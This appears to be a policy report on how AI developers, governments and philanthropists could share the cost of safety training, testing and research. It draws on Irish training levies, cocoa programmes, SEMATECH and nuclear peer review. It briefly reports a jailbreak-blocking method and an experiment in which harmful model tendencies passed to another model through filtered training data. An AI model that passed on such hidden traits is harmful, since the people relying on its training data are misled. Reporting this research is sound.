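The largest difference between AI and the drug industry is that AI has no regulator that can accept a shared test. Drug companies work together on kidney markers because a regulator's approval makes the result useful to all of them. Neither AISI nor CAISI decides whether a company may sell a model, so a developer that helps pay for a better test gets no easier route to market if its model passes. Illinois's audit requirement could begin to change this in 2028 if auditors accept common tests, because a developer would then save money by helping to write them.

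## Will rivals pay for shared safety training?

Suppose a developer spends £100,000 teaching an employee to design safety tests, and the skill makes the employee worth £60,000 a year more to any developer. A rival that spent nothing on the training can offer a raise of £50,000 and still gain £10,000 a year. If the first developer matches the offer, it gets back only £10,000 a year on its £100,000. If it doesn't, it loses the employee and gets nothing back, and after a few such losses it stops training people.

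Economists call this the poaching problem. Developers can't solve it by agreeing not to hire each other's staff, because competition law protects workers too. In 2010 Google, Apple, Intel and three other companies settled a US Justice Department case over such agreements.

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1964 that trainees will pay for skills that every employer can use. Competition between employers raises trainees' pay by the full value of the skill, so trainees can accept lower pay while learning. In the example, a trainee who gave up £100,000 would earn it back in 20 months. But many people can't afford to give up that much, and few would want to.

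Employers do sometimes pay for general training, and *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training*, by Acemoglu and Pischke, explains why. In real labour markets, training may raise pay by less than productivity, for example because rivals might not know how good the employee is, or because the employee might not want to move. If the training adds £60,000 a year to the employee's output but only £30,000 to their pay, the employer recovers its £100,000 in three years and four months. If pay rises by £50,000, recovery takes ten years. *Is Wage Compression a Necessary Condition for Firm Financed General Training?*, by Booth and Zoega, agrees that such a gap makes employers more willing to pay, but shows that they may pay without one.

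The gap is probably small for AI researchers, because developers compete so hard to hire them. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Beth Barnes of METR described pay at AI companies as "skyrocketing" and said METR's recruiting depended partly on its fundraising.

If four developers each paid £25,000 towards the training, none would lose much when the trainee moved to another member. But if the trainee's pay rises by the full £60,000, the benefit still goes to the trainee, and no developer profits unless the programme trains enough people to bring down the going rate. The developers would need another reason to pay, such as fear of an accident that harms the whole industry.

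### Levies and business networks in Ireland

A government can instead charge every employer a training levy, so that no employer saves money by letting others do the training. Ireland has done this since 2000 through its National Training Fund. Annual spending from the fund rose from €357 million in 2017 to about €909 million in 2023, according to *Roadmap for an evaluation of the National Training Fund* (Kelly, Staffa and colleagues, 2025).

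A levy makes employers pay, but it doesn't guarantee them the training they want. Only about 7% of the Irish levy money goes to programmes for firms. By the end of 2023 the fund had a surplus of about €1.54 billion, and in 2025 the government approved work on a bill that would let it spend most of the surplus on higher education. Money from a levy on AI developers could also be diverted unless the law stated what it was for.

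Skillnet Ireland, a state agency that gets money from the fund, is a closer model for AI developers. It supports more than 70 business networks, many made up of companies in the same industry, and the members pay part of the cost of courses that meet their common needs. A network for technology companies developed Ireland's first master's degree in AI.

In 2015, public grants paid €13.9 million of Skillnet's costs and firms paid €11.7 million, according to Indecon's *Evaluation of Skillnets Training Networks Programme, Finuas and ManagementWorks in 2015* (2018). Companies contributed €1.05 for every public euro when courses for jobseekers, which were free to firms, are excluded. The required match fell from 50% to 40% in 2019 to attract more firms. Indecon's *Evaluation of Skillnet Ireland in 2019-2020* (2022) says more firms then took part, but it was too early to be sure why.

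Indecon puts firms' contributions at €1.15 per public euro in 2019 and €0.68 in 2020, when the state paid more because of the pandemic. These ratios are rough, because Indecon also reports that firms provided 47% and 35% of network funding in those years, which would mean only €0.89 and €0.54. Skillnet Ireland reports that firms contributed €26.5 million and the state €47.5 million in 2025, which is €0.56 per public euro.

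That money trained 84,515 people at an average cost of about €880 each, of which firms paid about €310. An employer loses very little if someone leaves after a course like that. The Irish scheme is therefore weaker evidence of whether rivals would share the cost of training that takes months and costs £100,000.

It is also unclear how much extra training the subsidy produced. In Indecon's survey, 58% of managers believed that the courses had improved their firm's products or services, but this does not show whether the firms would have paid for training anyway. Indecon's *Evaluation of Skillnet Ireland in 2018* (2019) estimated "deadweight", the training that would have happened without the subsidy, from whether firms could have got similar training elsewhere. This could overstate deadweight, because a firm that could have bought a similar course might not have done so without a subsidy.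 Comparing supported firms with similar unsupported firms would be a better test, but Kelly and colleagues found that the data on firms were too incomplete for a full comparison.

### Training cocoa farmers

Chocolate companies face a problem similar to poaching when they train farmers. A farmer who learns from one company how to grow more cocoa may sell the crop to a rival. The industry has therefore treated farmer training as pre-competitive, meaning something rivals can work on together.

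The World Cocoa Foundation, an industry association, launched CocoaAction Brasil in October 2018 for an initial five years to raise yields, control pests and diseases, and improve farmers' living and working conditions. Near the end of that period, ConfectioneryNews' *CocoaAction Brasil notches up success in developing the country’s cocoa sector* (2023) reported that the programme had helped cocoa become a priority for local governments again. That may help farmers, but it isn't evidence that they earned more.

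IDH, a Dutch organisation, combines public money with investment from companies. From 2008 to 2012 it worked with two other organisations on a programme that helped cocoa farmers gain certification, which lets them sell their crop as sustainably grown. According to Comunicaffe, the programme showed that certification made business sense. IDH's next programme therefore paid only for work that went beyond certification, and only when companies matched the money. This rule is a good way to protect additionality because it moves public money away from work that companies already have a reason to fund.

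IDH later ran a programme for companies that use smaller quantities of cocoa. The Dutch agriculture ministry funded it from 2017, and eight companies supported investments in their suppliers, according to IDH's *Cocoa Origins Program* (2022). The programme trained or reached about 8,600 farmers in 2018 and 2019, by IDH's own count (2020), though the count doesn't measure what the farmers gained. So even fairly small competitors will join a co-funded scheme.

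MDF West Africa's *Evaluation of the Cocoa Rehabilitation and Intensification Programme* (2022) found that farming practices and productivity improved under a separate West African scheme, but yields remained far below what the farms could produce. Lack of training was probably not the farmers' only problem. Comunicaffe also lists poor organisation among farmers and a lack of infrastructure. AI evaluators could be in a similar position if they finished their training but couldn't get access to the models they had learned to test.

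### Who trains AI safety researchers?

Frontier developers mostly run their own programmes. Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part in its fellowship since early 2025. Each spends four months on a research project with a mentor from the company. Anthropic offered its 2026 fellows $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. That comes to about $125,000 (a little over £90,000) per fellow, not counting the mentor's time.

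Anthropic pays this although most fellows do not end up working for it. Over 35% of past fellows joined full-time, and if the same share of the 2026 fellows join, each recruit will have cost about $360,000. Anthropic gets to watch each candidate work for four months before making an offer, which rivals can't do, and it gets research on its own priorities. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks from only a handful of examples, and Anthropic made it a key part of the safeguards on its more dangerous models.

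OpenAI is running a similar pilot from September 2026 to February 2027. Fellows get a stipend, computing support and a mentor, but no access to the company's internal systems, according to OpenAI (2026). That protects its secrets but prevents fellows from practising on the systems an embedded evaluator would have to understand.

MATS, a non-profit that had trained 446 fellows by early 2026, is the closest thing to a shared training programme. Its mentors include staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and AISI, and MATS says about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. The latest fellows get housing and $6,400 a month, plus up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects.

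Philanthropists pay for nearly all of this. The donations listed in MATS's *Financial Transparency* add up to about $20.9 million in cash for 2025, and about 96% of that came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, which have the same main donors. No government appears on the list. The three frontier developers' listed gifts are all credits or access to products:

| Developer | Year | Estimated value |
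|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2024 | $35,000 |
| Google | 2025 | $100,000 |
| OpenAI | 2026 | $120,000 |

Together these gifts are worth about 1% of the cash MATS received in 2025. The mentors' time may be worth more. If we assume, for illustration, that a mentor gives five hours a week and an hour is worth $300, each mentor contributes $18,000 over 12 weeks, and 15 mentors contribute more than all three gifts combined. MATS doesn't state whether mentors work on company time, so it is unclear how much of this contribution comes from the developers.

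Developers have little reason to take over from philanthropists in funding shared safety training. Coefficient Giving can easily afford to keep paying for MATS, since it made about $400 million in AI safety grants in 2025, according to a rough estimate in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

Public money mostly pays for general AI training. The UK government's *Britain to be made AI match fit with £118 million skills package* describes £117 million for 12 centres that train doctoral students in AI. Some of those students may go into safety, but others will make models more capable. According to the UK government, Meta has given $1 million to bring AI specialists into British public services, but that partnership involves only one developer and one government and doesn't fund safety training.

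No known programme pools money from several frontier developers and a government to pay for safety training, although a small one could exist. The Alignment Project has this mix of funders, but it pays for research, and any training its researchers get is a by-product.

A pooled programme would add most by training people developers have the least reason to train, such as independent evaluators. A company that trains its own future employees can recover some of the cost, but it gains much less from training someone who will work for AISI or METR and may criticise its models. Public money could pay for those places, and developers could pay a fee for each graduate they hire. At $40,000 a graduate, 100 hires would raise $4 million, about a fifth of the cash MATS received in 2025. Anthropic already appears to spend far more than $40,000 on each recruit from its own fellowship.

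### Sharing what makes models safer

A developer that shares its safety training methods or data still has them, but it may lose its lead over rivals.

Suppose a new training method makes a model better at refusing dangerous requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones. The improvement would bring the developer £20 million in extra profit, mostly by attracting rivals' customers. If the developer publishes the method, rivals will copy it and most of that profit will disappear. A matching grant might cover half of the £1 million research cost, but that is far too little to replace the lost profit. Matching grants work better for methods that no customer would pay for.

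Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, to develop a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous information out of Claude, Anthropic's model. They then gave the company a list of warning signs that was not too secret to share. Anthropic used the list to build the filter, a classifier (an AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless).

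Anthropic and the agency tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts instead of real data, because the agency had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

Those figures imply that almost three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, whereas nearly all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations could still make no mistakes on 80. In real use, Anthropic's classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. Anthropic says a second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly recognised them as harmless.

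Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar filters with the agency. This is an example of sharing, but Anthropic gave up very little commercially, and it is unclear whether any rival has accepted the offer. The most valuable contribution came from the government, which supplied knowledge that no company could buy.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". In the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear*, she argues that the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. That is a fair objection to claims about how much danger the classifier prevents. A model might still help someone piece together public information, but the classifier's test results don't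 show how much difference that help would make.

In the same partnership, Anthropic did not publish what the agency's testers found in its models, because the subject was too sensitive, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The company planned to share the findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations.

Anthropic withheld those findings for security reasons, not to protect its sales. No developer is publicly known to have withheld a safety technique because it also improved the product. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a company that keeps a technique secret has no reason to announce it.

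Another risk of sharing training data is that a model can pick up traits of the model that generated it, even from data that seem unrelated to those traits. In an experiment by Anthropic's fellows, a model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way, even after rigorous filtering. This happened only when both models had started from the same base model, so rivals that train their own models from scratch should avoid this risk. Smaller developers that build on the same open model would need to check which model generated the shared data.

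If a technique improves both safety and the product, a government will probably do better to pay university researchers to develop it and require publication from the start. No developer then has to give up an advantage it already holds, although every developer benefits without paying.

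## How do programmes deal with free-riding and defection?

Organisers have six main ways to stop companies from leaving others to pay for research that every developer can use: dues tied to sales, matching grants with conditions, benefits for members only, subscriptions to single projects, published contributions, and a compulsory levy.

### Dues tied to sales

A flat fee has to be low enough for the smallest member to afford. Dues tied to sales can raise much more, and a fixed formula leaves companies less room to haggle over what each pays. SEMATECH, for example, charged 1% of chip sales up to a cap of $15 million, according to Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing*.

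Suppose an AI developer has revenue of $40 billion a year. At 1% of revenue, it would owe $400 million, about 11 times the value of the whole Alignment Project. SEMATECH's cap would reduce that to $15 million, about twice the $7.5 million OpenAI gave to the Alignment Project. The developer's dues would reach the cap in the first two weeks of the year.

Dues, however, are paid every year, while OpenAI announced a single grant. Six developers paying $15 million each would raise $90 million a year, which is a lot for safety research even if it is a small expense for the companies. That would fund two and a half programmes the size of the Alignment Project.

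Without the cap, the largest developer would pay $400 million a year. For that money, it could run its own programme, choose all the research and keep the results. It would also resent having the same single vote as a member that paid a fiftieth as much. A lower rate with a higher cap would probably work better. At 0.1%, the same developer would pay $40 million.

AI revenue is also harder to measure than chip sales. Google puts its models into search and office software, so it would have to decide how much of that income came from AI. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, so Microsoft and OpenAI might both count the same sale. A programme could instead charge by the computing power used for training, which is closer to the source of the danger. But developers keep those figures secret, and the charge would also fall on safety experiments unless the organisers exempted them.

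### Matching grants with conditions

When a project needs every developer to contribute, a government can prevent free-riding by withholding its money until all of them have paid. The four-developer testing facility described earlier worked this way. Ireland's training networks and IDH's cocoa programme also used matching rules, but no single company could block the funding by refusing to pay.

Matched funding can let developers contribute less than their intended share if the government overvalues what they give. Suppose a developer gives credits with a list price of £10 million that cost it £4 million to provide. A one-to-one match at list price brings in £10 million of public money, so the government pays £2.50 for every £1 the developer spends. The government would restore the intended ratio by counting only the credits that researchers use, valued at what they cost the developer. The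 developer would then have to show its costs to an auditor, which it may not like.

The threat to withhold public money also has to be believable. Paying the public share quarterly would help, because the funder could then respond to a missed contribution by withholding one quarter's grant instead of ending the programme.

### Benefits for members only

SEMATECH's members could get new machines before other companies. A safety programme could similarly reserve its tests for companies that pay, but excluding the others would also harm the public.

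Suppose a developer outside the programme is about to release a model, and the members have a test that could expose a dangerous flaw. The model has a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster that costs £2 billion if the test is withheld, and a 0.5% chance if it is shared, so withholding it adds £10 million to the expected harm. If the threat of exclusion would bring in £5 million in dues, the public loses more than the programme gains.

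The members may still prefer to withhold the test. If only a tenth of the harm would fall on them, withholding it costs them £1 million and brings in £5 million. (These figures are all invented.) A government that pays half the cost of such a programme should insist that they publish the test, because it represents the people who would bear the rest of the harm.

Threatening to withhold a safety test from developers that don't help pay for it may not work. An accident at one of these outsiders could lead to strict rules for every developer, or public anger at all of them, so the members would be tempted to share the test at the last moment. An outsider that expects this has no reason to pay.

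Programmes can avoid the conflict by publishing the tests and giving members other benefits, such as help running them. This approach is also safer under competition law.

Some information, such as a jailbreak that works on many models, is too dangerous to publish. Programmes should still share it with developers that owe dues, provided they can keep it secure and use it to fix their models.

### Paying project by project

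A company that dislikes part of a programme may pay for the rest if the organisers let it choose which parts to fund. Micron returned to SEMATECH on this basis. AI developers already choose which projects to support. Google, for example, is not a listed funder of the Alignment Project, but it has promised scientists to the AI Biosecurity Lab.

Letting developers choose which projects to fund makes free-riding less tempting, because each project can stop if its own subscribers don't cover the cost. But it also leaves the least commercial work short of money. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic pledged up to £200 million in help to a laboratory that could introduce health agencies to their products, while the largest known corporate contribution to the Alignment Project is OpenAI's £5.6 million. The £200 million figure counts credits at list price, which exaggerates the gap, but the difference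 is still large.

A surcharge on every subscription could also pay for what all the projects share, such as secure computers, lawyers and people who check the results. Part of it could fund research that no company would choose, although a large surcharge would drive subscribers away.

### Publishing who paid

Publishing each company's contribution lets rivals check whether it is paying its share, which they need to know if their own payments depend on what it pays. Publication may also embarrass companies that give little. MATS, the safety training programme, lists the gifts it has received with estimated values, so anyone can see how little developers have contributed.

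A list of contributors deters free-riding much less if it omits the sums. A company that gave £50,000 looks the same as one that gave £5 million, so companies can get the same recognition by giving only the minimum needed to be listed. Valuing credits at list price is also misleading. A useful list would show cash separately, count only the credits that researchers used, and compare each company's total contribution with its revenue.

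Organisers could also publish what they asked for and did not get. AISI could list the models it asked to test, when each developer provided access, and when each model was released. Publishing this list would cost almost nothing, though a developer might share less if it expected a public complaint whenever it provided a model late. Publicity also has little effect on a company whose customers don't care about safety.

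### A compulsory levy

A levy is the most reliable way to make everyone pay, because a developer can't avoid it by staying out of the programme. Ireland, for example, funds training through a levy on employers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear plants, recovers nearly all of its budget in fees from the companies it regulates.

A levy on AI developers could have a very low rate. If the developers it covered had combined revenue of $200 billion, a charge of 0.08% would raise $160 million, the sum Britain announced for AISI in October 2026. With a levy, unlike voluntary contributions, developers could not threaten to withdraw the money after an unwelcome test result.

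But a government needs a law to impose a levy, and it may spend the proceeds on something else, as the surplus in the Irish fund shows. A British levy would also have to cover companies based in America. It could apply to their British sales, but that would raise less money and might start a trade dispute. A levy would also pay for testers without giving them access to unreleased models, which the law would have to require separately.

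### Promises that depend on rivals

Defection is harder to deal with because a developer can pay its full share and still break a promise about how it will behave. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with the dangers of its models. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

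Anthropic argued that a pause by careful developers alone could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to study the most advanced models. The company has replaced the pledge with published roadmaps of its safety goals and reports on the risks of its models.

This is a serious argument, but the new condition weakens the promise when people would most want to rely on it. In a close race no developer has a significant lead, so if every developer adopted the same policy, none would have to stop, even if all of them thought stopping was wise. A promise to pause if certain rivals also pause would be more useful, although competition law makes it risky for the companies to arrange this among themselves.

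Anthropic changed its policy openly, and it had made the pledge to the public rather than to the members of a joint programme. However, it was one of the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. The companies set those thresholds themselves and can revise them, so a breach is hard to prove.

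In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, saying that it may adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

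OpenAI reasoned that strict safeguards on one model prevent less harm once a similar model is available without them. OpenAI is not publicly known to have used the clause. The clause's best feature is the promised announcement, because outsiders could then challenge the decision.

In the earlier example of repeated payments, each developer kept paying because it expected the others to stop if it stopped. OpenAI's clause also depends on a rival's conduct, but it is a poor deterrent. A developer that releases an unsafe model loses nothing when OpenAI relaxes its own safeguards, and may even gain because its model no longer looks unusually risky. Members of the public, who had no part in the first release, could be harmed instead.

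### Late and missing test access

Developers and governments have also disagreed about whether developers kept a promise of access. At Britain's AI summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments help test new models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had given AISI anything close to early access. One industry objection was that companies could not satisfy separate testers in every country.

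Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without the safety report it usually published with a new model, and released a short one about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was fulfilling them, and had earlier said that the March version was an experimental release.

A contract could have prevented much of that dispute by defining the release date as the day the first outside customer can use the model. It could also have specified how many weeks testers get before that date and what they must be given, such as a version without safeguards. Vague terms make it easier to sign up a reluctant company, but they also let the company deny that it has broken the agreement.

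### A government gets in the way

In September 2026 AISI lost access to a model in a way that no contract with a developer would have prevented. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not provided Claude Mythos 5.1. Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director.

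A senior American official gave Politico two reasons: the White House wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and the developers were American companies. The official said this was existing policy for every new frontier model. However, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, although the US government may have reviewed that model first.

A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment. Anthropic said it withheld Mythos 5.1 because only a set of American organisations had access to it, so the company appears to have complied. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

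The companies could not easily refuse. Earlier that year, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A developer that ignored a White House request might have faced a similar order.

The dispute eased in October, at least in public. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he did not list every model, and Google was not among the companies named in the reported request, so his statement doesn't establish whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology could not assume permanent access.

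Penalising a member for obeying its own government would make little sense, but excusing every government request would give companies an easy excuse to withhold access. A programme could ask the developer to disclose the request, say when it expects to provide access, and offer a substitute in the meantime. For example, British testers might work alongside CAISI's staff in the United States. Both governments would have to agree to this, and Britain would have to offer something the Americans wanted, such as its testers' expertise.

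### The White House Accord and the Paris call

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was one of two voluntary texts in late 2026 that tried to set common expectations for developers. President Trump and six companies signed it on 29 September, and it is only 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. Each company promised to monitor its models, assign an internal team to check the controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the results.

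Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord has no common testing method or auditor. A company can therefore meet the promise with a much weaker audit than its rival's. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute noted that voluntary commitments under President Biden included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports, which the Accord lacks.

The Paris call followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by President Macron. Its signatories promised common methods for evaluating models, a public collection of non-sensitive test results, and better sharing of warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promised to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training. In the full text, published as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and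 proportionate to the risk". A developer that dislikes a request for access could easily argue that the request is inappropriate or disproportionate.

| | White House Accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum members that signed | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Forum members outside | Amazon, Microsoft | Amazon, Google, Meta |
| Governments | United States | France, Canada and others, but not the US or China |
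| Outside testing | An auditor or evaluator for each company | Independent evaluators, where appropriate |
| Penalty for breaking a promise | None | None |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Accord and the Paris agreement. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign the Accord, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the Paris discussions, but the US government did not join the agreement.

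Sources differ even on who signed the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six governments and ten companies. Government.nl's list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. Some governments may have joined later, since BetaKit reported that the call remained open to new endorsements.

### What happens to a signatory that breaks its word?

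The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that the Accord imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The White House did not directly answer when the Associated Press asked how it would monitor the companies. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but a company that dropped its auditor would face no automatic consequence beyond bad publicity.

Companies that defect face one indirect threat. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against a company that publicly made the joint commitment's promises and then broke them, because the FTC can treat a false promise to customers as a deceptive practice. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it.

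This would work best against a clear breach, such as claiming to have an outside auditor when there was none. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust". The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which the president said would keep America dominant in AI, so he may be reluctant to pursue a company on which that dominance depends.

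The Paris call is no stronger on this point. In the Global News article *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa said he had no objection to the call's content but that it would fail without regulators to follow it up. The French safety group CeSIA made a similar complaint. The call could still help people detect a breach, because governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and an employee is often the first person to know that a company has skipped a test.

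People who use those channels would need real protection. In October, three researchers said that OpenAI had fired them and that fear and unclear rules were holding back safety work. OpenAI said they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, and other employees may decide that reporting a problem isn't worth the risk.

The American chemical industry adopted Responsible Care, a safety code without penalties, in the late 1980s, after the Bhopal disaster in India had damaged its reputation. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that members did not reduce their pollution faster than comparable non-members, and some of their results suggested that members improved more slowly. The code may have attracted companies that wanted the reputational benefits of membership without doing much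 to improve.

### How nuclear operators check each other

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, because they feared that another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

About every two years, INPO sends a team of its own staff and experienced people from other operators to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team watches the work, inspects equipment and interviews managers, and INPO then rates the plant. INPO keeps the ratings from the public, but Rees describes private meetings at which the operators' chief executives learned how each plant had done. Executives with poor ratings had to face the other executives, whose business they were putting at risk.

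The operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when setting premiums, so a bad rating can also cost an operator money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can see INPO's findings and order a plant to close.

US nuclear plant operators have a direct financial stake in each other's safety. If an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, federal law makes every operator contribute, with a cap of more than $150 million for each reactor it runs. A similar rule for AI would make developers value their rivals' safety tests more, so less public money would be needed to get them to pay for those tests.

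The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO's peer pressure depends on the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant repeatedly for years, according to Rees, but its managers did not fix the problems. In March 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then bluntly blamed the company's management. The shutdown had given the owner a reason to listen, and senior executives left the following year.

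American nuclear plants became much more reliable. They produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000, while emergency shutdowns became much rarer. This fits the view that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) helped, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Every operator joined INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare with members.

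Changes in ownership explain part of the later improvement. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, 2012) estimated that deregulation and consolidation raised the plants' operating performance by about 10%. INPO's reviews also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage in time.

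The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is reasonable evidence that peer review can work when a regulator and an insurer back it, though nobody has isolated the effect of peer review. AI developers would find this arrangement harder to copy. Most nuclear operators in 1979 had their own regional customers, so they lost no sales by teaching another operator to run its plant safely. An Anthropic engineer who spent two weeks inspecting OpenAI would learn about products that compete with Anthropic's.

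Independent evaluators could do the inspections instead. METR already works inside both companies and could tell each board how its controls compare with the other's, provided it kept launch dates and product plans out of the comparison. An insurer could then reward a good result. If a developer paid $50 million a year for insurance and a good review earned it a 20% discount, it would save $10 million. That is about four times the $2.4 million estimated earlier for a permanent team of six evaluators. (The insurance figures are invented.)

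SAFA might organise such reviews, but the version The Information described would have no regulator to enforce its warnings. Li quotes a sceptic who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum and thought that companies and officials sometimes respond to public concern by setting up another organisation. SAFA could answer that criticism by adopting a penalty that would matter to its founders, such as publishing the name of any member that refuses a review.

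The AI programmes and agreements of late 2026 used few of these devices. In the table, "none known" means that the organisers had not announced one.

| Device | Frontier Model Forum | Alignment Project | AI Biosecurity Lab | White House Accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dues tied to sales | Fees, with no known link to sales | No | No | No | No |
| Conditional matching | No | None known | None known | No | No |
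| Members-only benefits | Yes, safety warnings | No | None known | No | No |
| Payment by project | Yes, for the AI Safety Fund | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Published contributions | No | Some | Pledges only | No | No |
| Compulsory levy | No | No | No | No | No |
| Outside review of developers | No | No | No | Promised | Promised, where appropriate |
| Penalty for breaking a promise | None known | None known | None known | No | No |

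## How does a programme move from doing the work to facilitating it?

A programme whose members pay their share must still decide how long its own staff should do the work. Having staff run the tests makes sense at first, when hardly anyone else knows how to test a frontier model. It becomes a bottleneck when developers release models faster than one public body can test them. But if the programme steps back too early, the testing may stop.

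| Stage | What the programme does | When it is safe to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Direct delivery | Its own staff run the tests | Other people get similar results with the same method |
| Publishing tools | It releases software and methods | Experts agree on a standard for a good test |
| Training and accreditation | It teaches testers and certifies the good ones | Several competent testers are independent of the developers |
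| Part-payment | It pays a share of what developers spend on those testers | Developers keep buying as the subsidy falls |
| Convening | It updates the standard and checks the testers' work | This is the last stage, but the programme needs enough skill to step back in |

A programme can test directly whether outside firms are competent to take over its work. It could build 20 known faults into a model and ask its own staff and two firms to look for them. If the staff find 16, one firm finds 15 and the other finds 6, only the first firm is ready, even if both firms use the same software.

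Paying demand is harder to judge, because developers may like a test at half price and refuse it at full price. Say an assessment costs £1 million and is worth £650,000 to a developer. With a 50% subsidy the developer pays £500,000 and buys it. If the programme cuts the subsidy by ten percentage points a year, the developer still buys at £600,000 and stops at £700,000. The programme then knows roughly what the test is worth to the developer, and can restore the subsidy or ask for a law. (These figures are invented.)

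### SEMATECH's underused factory

SEMATECH, the American chip consortium, lasted long enough to change its role. It first planned to spend more than 80% of its budget in-house, developing better ways of making chips in its own factory, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1992). DARPA, which managed the public half of the money, doubted the plan. Before providing funding in May 1988, it got SEMATECH to promise that at least 20% would go to outside research.

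The factory, in Austin, Texas, soon ran into trouble. In the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience*, Gordon Moore of Intel recalls that some members expected it to give them the next generation of technology, while others wanted joint research on manufacturing. SEMATECH also learned that it could do little to improve manufacturing without running a factory at full volume, and its charter barred it from making chips for sale.

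SEMATECH's members were already doing their own manufacturing research and spending far more on it than the consortium was. Their American equipment suppliers needed help much more, and in 1989 SEMATECH began moving its money to them.

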